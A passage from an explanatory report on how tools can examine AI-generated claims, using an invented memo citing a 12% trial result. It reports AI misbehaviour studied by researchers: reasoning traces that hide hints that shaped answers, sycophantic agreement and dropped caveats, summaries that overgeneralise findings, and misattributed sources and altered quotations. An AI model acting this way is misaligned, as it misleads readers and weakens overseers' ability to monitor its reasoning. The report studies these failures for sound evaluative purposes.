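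Some later descriptions are less careful. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, describes low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding". A tool that repeated this to the official would be judging the answer favourably when it had measured only consistency. The tool should instead report "all ten answers gave 12%" and add that a model can repeat an error.

Recent tests suggest that consistent errors are common. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small open model answered reading-comprehension questions ten times each, and all ten outputs were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates when they tested four models on seven sets of questions at the bank BNY. For 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations,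 depending on the set, all the answers fell into one group, so the entropy was zero. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the standard measure had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, so on several sets it was no better than guessing.

Part of that weakness may come from how the answers were grouped. Farquhar and colleagues asked whether answers implied each other, while Pawar and colleagues converted answers into lists of numbers and grouped those that were close together. Two sentences that differ only in a figure can be very close by that measure. When the task was to read amounts off handwritten cheques, standard semantic entropy scored exactly 0.500 for GPT-5.4. A graded measure that used the same similarities without sorting the answers into groups scored 0.774, so the grouping had evidently hidden some disagreement. If a tool compares answers such as "12%" and "5%", its designers should check that the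 grouping method can tell them apart before anyone relies on it.

Another test is to reword the request. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rewords the question from errors that recur under every wording. It calls the recurring errors confabulations, which is almost the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word, so a tool would do better to avoid it. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) also treats an answer's consistency across prompts as separate from its correctness.

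For the memo, the tool could send "What have trials of this programme found?" ten times and compare the counts with those for the colleague's request. This question changes more than the wording, because it drops the request for favourable evidence. It tests whether the colleague's request shaped the figure, as asking for evidence against the programme does.

### Stated confidence

An assistant may write "I am 90% sure", either unprompted or because someone asked for a number. The tool can copy this number from the chat, but its meaning depends on the assistant's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An assistant that marks 100 answers as 90% certain is well calibrated at that level if 90 are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only 60 are.

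Researchers often summarise calibration by sorting answers into bands of stated confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps with weights for the number of answers:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in band) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose the same assistant also marks 100 answers as 60% certain and gets 55 of them right. Each band holds half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points.

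A confidence number can be well calibrated and still not be useful. An assistant that says "60%" after every answer and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its numbers don't help the official tell true claims from false ones. That ability is called discrimination, and AUROC measures it. Farquhar and colleagues tested a method that uses the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked about its own answer. Its AUROC averaged 0.698, well above guessing, and seemed to improve with larger models. On the biographies, asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true worked less well than semantic entropy. These results concern discrimination in older models and don't provide a calibration curve that a tool could apply to an assistant today.

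Newer models still make confident errors. Pawar and colleagues used the probabilities that models assigned to their own words to measure confidence on questions where all the sampled answers agreed. Depending on the question set, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations showed less uncertainty than the typical correct answer. A percentage written in a chat is a different measure, but designers should not assume it avoids this problem.

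A tool can report "the assistant gave its confidence as 90%" and add whether anyone has tested the calibration of that version of the assistant on similar questions. If no one has, the tool should not convert the assistant's number into a probability that the claim is true. If the assistant gave no number, the tool should label any number it gives when asked afterwards as a new answer to a new request.

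### Written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps look like the ideal record of how the model arrived at 12%, but the tool often cannot get them. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed seven providers in March 2026. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed users the raw reasoning, while Anthropic showed a summary in its chat interface and gave the raw text only through its programming interface. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models it used never exposed the raw reasoning and often returned an empty summary. Its researchers declined to assess the summaries because they might not reflect the underlying reasoning.

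Even the raw text of a model's reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, select the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In the best-known 2025 test, by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Young's *Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 models with public weights and found rates from about 40% to 90%.

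The answer itself is even less complete. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined about 10,500 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint. In 55% of them, the reasoning contained words connected with the hint but the answer did not, and in another 12% neither did. He searched for keywords, so he would have missed paraphrases and may have counted some irrelevant uses. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports faithfulness rates from 70% to 83% for the same responses, depending on the classifier used to score them.

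An assessment tool should still use the model's written reasoning. Young notes an argument by Baker and colleagues that this reasoning can be informative for people monitoring a model even when it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation. If the reasoning contains "the user wants supportive evidence, so I will give a positive figure", the tool should quote it, because it gives the official a specific reason for doubt. If the reasoning contains nothing like this, the tool still cannot report that the request had no influence. The tool also shouldn't present a list of steps as the way the model reached the figure, but it can accurately introduce them with "The assistant wrote the following before its answer".

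### Matches in the training text

If the 12% figure came from the model's training, it might be possible to find the page it came from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does part of this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes their training data. The system searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), in about four and a half seconds per answer.

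The system is fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary. The system finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeping each stretch within a single sentence. It then scores each stretch by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens and keeps those with the lowest scores, which tend to be long or unusual. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the test. Finally, it fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the request and the answer.

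In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The user clicks on the phrase, sees a training document containing it, and can usually follow a link to the original web page. This helps with fact-checking, but Liu and colleagues caution that a matching document is neither a cause of the answer nor supporting evidence for it. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", though she found the connection intuitive.

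In *Olmo 3*, its November 2025 announcement of a later model family, Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data". Simon Willison, a software developer, tried the tracing tool on a biography of himself and described the result in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025). The model wrongly stated that he worked at Anthropic, and the tool matched stock phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to documents about other people. This was a single trial, but the memo's sentence could easily produce the same result, because "raised scores by 12%" probably appears in reports on dozens of unrelated programmes. Kelly anticipates this problem, warning that after a model has invented a source, a provenance tool might "dutifully but naively" point to something similar in the training data.

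Exact matching also misses real sources when the wording changes. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables in code, and OLMoTrace fell well behind a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens. So a missing match does not show that the model made the figure up.

Other methods try to measure influence directly. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, estimates how strongly training documents affect a model's predictions. The scores for individual documents were too noisy for his purpose, so he combined them into 576 categories of topic and format. The combined scores can show which kinds of text support a general ability, but they can't identify the page that a particular figure came from. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to produce each answer with a tag naming its origin. A designer would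 need to test these tags as carefully as any other output.

For most commercial assistants, the providers keep the training data private, and in those cases the tool should report that it could not search the data. Where it can search, it may report "this phrase appears word for word in the following training document" and show enough of the surrounding text for the official to see whether the document is about the right programme.

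### A production record for the memo

A minimal record fits on one page. In the invented case, the colleague exported the chat, and the next day the tool sent the original request to the same version of the AI ten more times.

| Item | Finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ExampleChat 4.2, default settings, 3 March 2026 | Whether another version would give the same figure |
| Request | "Find evidence that the programme works." No earlier messages or files. The provider's own instructions were not visible. | Whether a neutral request would produce the figure |
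| Search and pages | The log records no search and no retrieved pages. | Whether the trial exists |
| Ten repeat answers | 12% four times, 5% three times, no effect three times | Which figure is right, if any |
| Neutral request | Not run | Whether the figure depends on the wording |
| Stated confidence | None given | How often this version is right about local programmes |
| Written reasoning | The provider supplied an empty summary. | What led the model to 12% |
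| Training data | Not public, so the tool could not search it | Whether the figure comes from a published text |

Half of these entries are gaps. The tool could fill the one for the neutral request in a few minutes, but the others depend on the provider. The official still learns that the assistant had been asked for support, had no search results to work from, and gave a different result in six of the ten repeat answers. These are good reasons to keep the figure out of a ministerial briefing until someone finds the trial. The record doesn't show that the figure covers only pupils who attended every session, because the assistant included that limit in its answer and the colleague left it out.

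## Examining how an answer travels and how readers take it

Suppose someone finally finds the report of the 2024 trial. The 12% figure is real, but it applies only to some pupils. By now a local council has copied the memo's sentence into a public paper that recommends buying the programme, and the finding exists in four versions.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trial report, 2024 | "Pupils who attended every session scored 12% higher than the comparison group after one term (95% confidence interval 1% to 23%). Among all pupils enrolled, the difference was 4% and may be due to chance." |
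| Assistant's answer, March 2026 | "A 2024 trial found the reading programme raised scores by 12%. The figure applies to pupils who attended every session." |
| Memo | "A 2024 trial found the reading programme raised scores by 12%." |
| Council paper | "The department has confirmed that the reading programme raises scores by 12%." |

The assistant left out the comparison group, the length of the trial, the result for all pupils, and the confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The colleague cut the limit on attendance. The council left out the year and the trial, changed the verb to the present tense, and named the department as the source, although the department had confirmed nothing.

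### Comparing versions

A tool can find these changes by filling in the same short form for each version: who took part, what the researchers compared them with, the size of the effect, the period, how sure the researchers were, and where the statement comes from. Then it marks each entry as kept, changed, lost or added. For the council, the tool might report, "The trial report gives 12% for pupils who attended every session and 4% for all pupils. The council paper gives 12% without limiting it to pupils who attended every session."

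Software that compares texts word by word can catch a missing number or a change of tense, but it cannot detect that "may be due to chance" and "the evidence is uncertain" mean roughly the same, so a person or a language model has to compare the meanings. A model can make the same omissions as the assistant, so the tool should print the two passages side by side for the official to check.

Kelly names several of these changes. In confidence laundering, uncertainty turns into unwarranted certainty. In displaced authority, a text erases or misattributes the source of its knowledge, as the council paper does. In temporal drift, readers or writers ignore a change in a term's meaning. This would apply here if the council now measured "reading scores" with a different test from the one in the trial.

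Small losses add up when a claim is copied several times. If each writer independently kept a given qualification 80% of the time, it would survive all three steps from trial report to council paper only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Nobody at the council could notice the loss from the memo alone.

Some losses are harmless, since a memo cannot repeat a whole trial report, and some copies are more cautious than their originals. The tool should report both kinds of change and let the official decide whether they matter. Here the missing 4% matters a great deal, because the council will pay for every pupil who enrols.

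### How often AI summaries widen a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured the step from a research text to an AI summary. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts, drawn from 200 in leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles, drawn from a set of 100. They classed a text as generalised if its statements of results did at least one of three things:

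- described a whole category without a number or a specific group, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- used the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people in the study;
- recommended an action.

In one of their examples, the summary loses almost every detail on the form described above. A medical abstract stated that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added a general assurance of safety.

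Of 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. Such conclusions were more common in summaries by some of the newer models, and for most of those models the number rose further when the researchers told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Source of the text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
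| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, so adding "be accurate" to a request may not help. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, much as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they did not test this. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

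The researchers also compared the AI summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The AI summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the expert summaries contained a generalised conclusion (odds of 1 to 4), about 55% of the AI summaries would, which is less than three times the percentage.

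These counts do not measure how often summaries mislead readers, because the researchers took each original as the standard and did not ask whether a broader statement was justified. They also counted changes as slight as "did not result in" becoming "does not significantly increase", which few readers would notice. They report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalised conclusions (40 against 20, p = .064). That result is just short of significance, so it is weak grounds for calling the model faithful. The researchers tested the newer models in March 2025, so a designer would need to repeat the test on whichever assistant the department uses now.

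### Whether the source supports the sentence

Assistants also change what they take from news reports. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorial slant and whether they separated opinion from fact.

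The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a problem of any size in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini raised the overall rate of significant problems considerably, with such problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

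Comparing the answers with their sources would reveal several of the errors. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but its source suggested that he lacked "preparation". Perplexity rewrote a trade union leader's words and kept the quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

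A citation needs three separate checks: whether the link works, whether the page covers the subject, and whether a passage on the page supports the sentence that cites it. In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini credited Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The same answer took another claim from Wikipedia, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article. A tool should follow a chain of sources like this as far as it can and report where it stopped. Karnatak and colleagues add that users need to see how strongly the evidence supports a claim. The trial report fully supports "12% for pupils who attended every session" but only partly supports "raises scores by 12%".

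The study has some weaknesses. Journalists rated how assistants handled their own employers' work, and the broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want regulators to act. Each question also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users ask for this, and the request may have caused sourcing errors that they would not encounter.

In the BBC's own sample of AI answers, the share with significant problems fell from 51% of 362 answers in its first study, in December 2024, to 37% of 237 in 2025. However, the first study used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison shows only a rough direction of change.

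The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. In July it was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The nearest equivalent is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but several chatbots gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations, the same kind of error as applying the 12% to every pupil.

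*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report on the benchmark by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, gives examples from the summer of 2026. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini took a total of 14,526 up to 1 August, subtracted 2,316 for July and answered 12,210. The subtraction was right, but the result still included arrivals on 1 August. A tool that compared the answer with its source would miss this error unless it also checked the dates each number covers. Full Fact used different questions and scoring from the EBU, so its results cannot show whether assistants have improved since 2025.

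### What a signed history proves

To compare versions, someone has to have kept them. Content Credentials are a way of attaching a signed history to a file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. For an image, it works like this:

1. The camera or editing program writes a list of statements about the file, such as "a generative AI model created this image" or "someone cropped it". The list can also name earlier files that went into this one.
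2. The program calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file's contents.
3. The signer uses a private cryptographic key to sign the statements and the hash together. A certificate links the key to a company, product or other signer.
4. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and checks whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

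A valid signature shows who signed the record and that neither the record nor the signed content has changed since. The statements about origin and edits are still only the signer's claims, although a false one can now be traced to a key. The signature is not evidence that the content is true. If the council signed its paper as a PDF, the signature would be valid despite the misleading sentence in the paper.

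The record is also easy to lose. Many websites discard metadata, information stored alongside a file's visible content, when they resize or convert an image. A screenshot creates a new file without the old record. Software can sometimes recover the history by recognising an invisible watermark or looking up the image in a database, but only if someone added the watermark or database entry in advance. A tool should distinguish an "invalid" record from a "missing" one. "Invalid" means that the file and its record do not match or that the signature fails. The official can learn almost nothing from a missing record, because most files never had one.

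Pasting text causes the same loss. The colleague copied the sentence into the memo without the chat history. Some providers can add a statistical watermark to the text itself by slightly favouring certain word choices in a pattern that software can detect. The watermark can survive copying, but rewording weakens it. Detection also needs a fair amount of text, and the memo's sentence has only 11 words. The official would learn far more from an exported chat log attached to the memo than from any of these marks.

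### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires some of this marking. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Amendments that the Council of the EU adopted in June gave older systems until 2 December 2026. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* describes this as the amendments' only extension to Article 50.

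Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists an exception for standard editing help that does not substantially change the original's meaning, such as AI-assisted translation. Breaching the transparency duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Organisations that use AI systems, which the Act calls deployers, have separate duties to disclose deepfakes and to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, the disclosure must be clear and come no later than the reader's first exposure. The duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has controlled it, and someone takes responsibility for publishing it.

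A code of practice from 10 June 2026 sets out ways to comply with Article 50 of the AI Act, and the European Commission found it adequate in July. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes that the code is voluntary but the article's duties are binding.

If the department and the council were in the EU, the assistant's provider would have to mark the original answer, but the mark might not survive being pasted into the memo. The memo is internal, so the duty to disclose published text probably would not cover it. The council paper is public, but the council only copied a sentence and may not count as a deployer of the assistant. If a council officer reviewed the paper and took responsibility for it, the exemption would apply anyway. A resident could therefore read an AI-written figure in a public document that lawfully carries no label. A tool that finds no label should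 report only that, without suggesting that a person wrote the text.

### What can be observed of the reader

The same sentence can also mislead one reader and not another. How readers take an answer is harder to examine than how it travels, because a tool has no direct access to what readers believe, only to what they write or do.

Officials with different prior beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same report, so an optimistic conclusion is not a sign of bias. Unequal checking is better evidence of bias. If an official opens the source for every disappointing figure but accepts encouraging figures without checking, a preference for good news may be influencing their judgment, although they may have skipped those sources because they had already read them.

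An expert can fill in details that a summary leaves out. A diabetes specialist might already know the doses and duration of the dulaglutide trial, whereas the official has only the summary. But a job title is a poor guide to what someone knows about a particular claim. Peters and Chin-Yee worry about practising doctors as well as trainees, since both use chatbots to summarise research. A former teacher at the council might know little about confidence intervals but still see at once that hardly any pupil attends every session.

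Time pressure is hard to infer from reading time, because a reader who spends four seconds on a paragraph may be rushed, bored or already familiar with it. Recording whether someone opened the cited source is more useful, though people can open a page without reading it.

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 4% of people always or often clicked through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, and only about 10% of people in the wider survey used chatbots for news each week. The difference may reflect how few people use chatbots for news, so it cannot show that those who do are less careful.

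### Fluency, length and the confidence gap

Measuring how fluency affects belief requires giving similar readers the same facts in two styles of writing. No tool can detect the effect by watching one person read one text, because a reader who believed a smooth sentence might have believed a clumsy one as well. Length requires the same kind of comparison, because a longer answer may persuade people with additional evidence or only with additional words. To separate these, a researcher can add sentences that repeat the answer without supporting it and see whether readers' confidence rises.

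Karnatak and colleagues cite earlier research in which users treated fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility even when it did not reflect accuracy. The broadcasters in the EBU/BBC study noticed that the assistants' confidence rarely varied. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days. These examples show that the text was overconfident, but they don't measure what the public would have believed.

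Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between a model's confidence and the confidence that readers infer from its text. To measure such a gap, researchers could record the probability a model assigned to each of its answers, then show readers the text without those numbers and ask how likely each answer is to be right.

| | 60 right answers | 40 wrong answers | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
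| Model's average confidence | 75% | 50% | 65% |
| Readers' average confidence | 82% | 77% | 80% |

In the table, the model is overconfident by 5 percentage points and its readers by 20, so 15 points of the readers' overconfidence arise between the model's numbers and their reading of the text. The model's confidence also differs by 25 points between right and wrong answers, while the readers' differs by only 5, so most of the model's information about which answers to doubt did not reach the readers.

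A general warning that lowered every reader's confidence by 20 points would correct the average and leave the 5-point difference as it was.

### When an assistant agrees with its user

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with its user. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published alongside the news study lists it as an error to monitor, under inappropriate sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. Sycophancy changes what the assistant writes, and it can also affect how the reader judges the answer, because the reader may take the agreement as independent support.

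The odds calculation used earlier for the official shows how much that support is worth. As before, an assistant that ignores the user's opinion asserts a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% when it is false. Now suppose that in a share s of cases it simply repeats whatever the user suggested, and that the official has suggested the claim. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is then

[s + (1 − s) × 0.9] / [s + (1 − s) × 0.3]

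If the assistant disagrees, it cannot have been repeating the suggestion. It disagrees in (1 − s) × 0.1 of cases when the claim is true and (1 − s) × 0.7 of cases when the claim is false. The factor (1 − s) cancels, so the ratio is 1/7 for any s below 1.

| Share of cases in which it repeats the user | Ratio if it agrees | Belief after agreement, from 50% | Belief after disagreement, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
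| None | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Half | 1.46 | 59% | 12.5% |
| All | 1 | 50% | It never disagrees |

An official who doesn't know that the assistant is sycophantic would move to 75% when the evidence justifies only 59%. On these assumptions, the assistant's disagreement is still as strong as evidence as it would be if the assistant weren't sycophantic, so an official who asks for support and gets an objection should take the objection seriously.

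The official cannot see s, but a tool can look for signs of it. The tool can quote the request, and it can start new chats that suggest a 5% effect or no effect to see whether the assistant's figure shifts to match. It can also test for what Karnatak and colleagues call interactional humility, which means that a system keeps its warnings about its own limits when a user asks for confirmation or pushes back. If the assistant first wrote that the 12% applied only to pupils who attended every session, then dropped that condition when the colleague replied "So it works?", the log would contain both versions.

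To measure how an assistant's agreement affects readers' beliefs, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that agrees with them or one that doesn't, keep the facts the same, and compare how their beliefs change. The experiment by Jones and colleagues cannot be used to estimate this effect, because its model argued for an assigned answer whatever the participant thought.

### The cost of examining readers

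A tool that tracked the official's responses for long enough might show that the official readily accepts figures that are short and favourable and arrive just before a deadline. A designer could use that profile to decide when the tool should suggest another look at the source. Anyone who wanted a false figure accepted, such as the company running the tool, a later owner, or a supplier of reading programmes with access to the data, could use the same profile to choose how to word the figure and when to present it.

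Profiling can lead to steering even when nobody means harm. Suppose the tool shows extra warnings to officials it classes as enthusiasts but not to those it classes as sceptics. Two people with the same memo would receive different reports for reasons unrelated to the trial, and part of any difference in their conclusions would come from how the tool had classified them. Auditors would also struggle to check such a tool, because no single report would represent what its users see.

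At work, readers may be unable to refuse. A manager who could see which staff "accept AI claims too quickly" might use the record in appraisals, and staff would learn to click on sources just to look careful. Karnatak and colleagues hold that a system is trustworthy only if it recognises its users as people with knowledge of their own. A tool that classed the former teacher as a novice and simplified the report could remove the attendance figures, which that reader understands especially well.

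The EU AI Act restricts some of the more intrusive methods. Article 50 requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people affected, and another article bans it in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. A designer who records only clicks and reading times would probably fall outside those rules, but could still build a revealing profile.

There is a reasonable case for some tailoring, because a reader who doesn't know what a confidence interval is needs an explanation that a statistician would find tedious. A tool can serve both by putting the explanation behind a link and letting each reader decide whether to open it. Everyone then has access to the same facts, and the tool doesn't need to guess what each reader knows.

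### Asking readers or inferring their views

The official's starting view is the most useful fact about how they take the report, because without it nobody can tell how much the report changed their mind. The simplest way to learn it is to ask: "Before you read the memo, how likely did you think it was that this programme raises scores by at least 10% for all pupils who enrol?" Suppose the official writes 70% and changes it to 20% after seeing the trial report. The official can compare that change with the evidence, notice if it seems too large or too small, and correct the first number if it was a mistake.

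The answer may be wrong, because people misremember what they thought before they read something, and an official whose manager supports the programme may write down a safe number. Others had no view until they saw the memo, so the form should allow "I had no opinion". Writing down an estimate may also make people reluctant to abandon it, or more careful in reaching it, so designers need to consider when the tool should ask for it.

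Inferring an official's view from behaviour takes no effort from the official and might reveal a preference they have not noticed. It also makes mistakes the official cannot see. Suppose 250 of 1,000 readers are strongly biased towards the programme, and a detector flags 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. It would flag 200 of the biased readers and 150 of the other 750, so about 43% of those flagged would not be strongly biased. Most of these wrongly flagged readers could not object because they would not know the tool had classified them.

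For ordinary use, asking officials is better than recording their behaviour. The question should be optional, the answer should stay on the official's own device, and the tool should give the same findings whatever the official writes. Behavioural records are more defensible in a study with volunteers, where researchers can compare groups, publish only the totals and delete the individual records afterwards.

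## Building the tool as a set of questions: the Epistemic Suite and older checklists

The chat log, the repeat answers and the trial report are separate pieces of evidence, so a designer has to decide which of them a tool collects for a given claim, in what order, and when it stops. A written list of questions is the simplest tool that settles these choices. Kelly's Epistemic Suite is a long list made for the output of language models. Medicine, intelligence work and fact-checking have shorter, older lists.

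### What the Suite contains

Kelly builds the Suite on three principles:

- Users examine how a system produced an answer before they judge whether it is true.
- A finding should make a problem clear enough for people to decide what to do, even if it does not settle who is right. Kelly calls this traction.
- The method must answer its own questions. A user should be able to ask why a passage drew a flag and what assumptions lay behind it. Kelly calls this reflexivity.

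A lens is one set of diagnostic questions aimed at one kind of failure. The Suite has twenty, in four groups.

| Group | What the lenses cover |
|---|---|
| Foundational (4) | Certainty that the evidence does not support; analysis that repeats itself; gaps between what an organisation professes and does; "universal" facts that hide where they came from |
| Cultural and affective (6) | Whose work dominates the citations; claims to sole authority; one culture's ideas forced into another's terms; human limits such as fatigue; stories that are too neat; slogans that replace argument |
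| Error and drift (5) | Typical AI errors such as invented sources; terms that change meaning; deep conflicts between goals; apologies without improvement; triage |
| Governance (5) | Strain on the conversation; missing opposing views; consent to criticism; ideas presented as timeless; science stretched beyond its scope |

The findings take four forms: flags on a passage, annotations, maps of contradictions, and suspension logs, which record why the analysis stopped and what would allow it to resume. Each finding includes the name of its lens, one sentence stating the problem, a quotation as evidence, a reason, and a strength rating (none, weak, moderate or strong). The quotation is the most useful part because a reader can compare it with the text.

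### Pasting the method into a model

The Suite needs no special software. The user copies all of Appendix B into a chat with a language model, adds the passage, and asks the model to run one or more lenses on it. In the training steps, the user tells the model that its role is to detect patterns, not determine truth, then introduces the lenses one at a time and checks that the model can answer "no findings". If the system has no memory, the user has to start again in each new chat.

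Kelly prefers pasting because it keeps the instructions where people can see them. Pasting also makes the official rely on a language model to examine a language model. Kelly concedes that a model may repeat the Suite's vocabulary without analysing anything, so he tells users to demand a plain-language justification for each finding. This can expose circular reasoning, but the model generates the justification too.

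The same caution applies to the ratings of strength. Karnatak and colleagues advise designers not to base warnings on a model's own assessments of itself, because models often say they are nearly certain regardless of how accurate they are. The model also writes the Suite's ratings, so until someone tests their calibration, the official can't know how much to trust a rating of "strong".

A model given the lens instructions also can't examine material it hasn't been given. The first principle concerns the prompt, the training data and the settings, but most of the lens instructions describe features of wording. If the user pastes in only the memo, the model has just 11 words to examine, so the user should also paste in the chat log and any sources.

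### Three lenses on the memo

The table applies three lenses by hand to the sentence "A 2024 trial found the reading programme raised scores by 12%".

| Lens | Using the memo alone | With the chat log and trial report |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence laundering | "Raised scores by 12%" has no qualification and no named source. | The trial report gives a range of 1% to 23%. The memo gives only 12%. |
| Error taxonomy | Unsupported claim: the memo gives no author, title or publisher for the trial. | The trial exists. The memo still does not say where to find it. |
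| Narrative coherence | No findings. One sentence cannot show what its writer left out. | The memo omits the limit to pupils who attended every session, and the 4% difference among all enrolled pupils. |

As a further test for the confidence lens, Kelly suggests changing the supporting evidence to see whether the confidence changes too. The colleague could tell the assistant that the difference among all pupils was only 4% and may be due to chance. If the assistant still wrote flatly that the programme raised scores by 12%, its tone would not depend on the evidence.

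A made-up claim could pass the confidence lens if it sounds careful, because a model working from the text alone can judge only its tone. For example, "The programme may have raised scores by about 12%", followed by a fake reference in the right format, contains both a qualification and a source.

The missing 4% is the finding that matters most to the official, and it comes from the trial report. Comparing the versions side by side would have revealed it without any lens. The narrative lens adds a reminder to ask what a tidy sentence leaves out. Kelly accepts that the lens's findings stay provisional when no other account is available.

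### Deciding how much to check and when to stop

Few people would run twenty lenses on every sentence. One of the lenses, the triage protocol, matches the effort to the stakes. The model can suggest beginning, pausing or deferring, and the user decides. Kelly recommends one or two foundational lenses for routine material, three or four for contested material, and many only when the stakes are high, as they would be if the memo were going to a minister.

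In Appendix A, Kelly argues that no formula can capture this decision. He begins with a simple rule, where F is a flag and A is the activation of a lens:

F → A

A flag alone should not be enough, because more analysis may be unwelcome or out of proportion. He therefore adds C, the judgement that going on is appropriate:

(F ∧ C) → A

Only a person can decide whether C holds. The protocol may also call for suspension, S, which gives F → (A ∨ S), a formula that doesn't determine whether to activate or suspend. Kelly considers this openness a strength, but it means two officials with the same memo could run different lenses and receive different reports.

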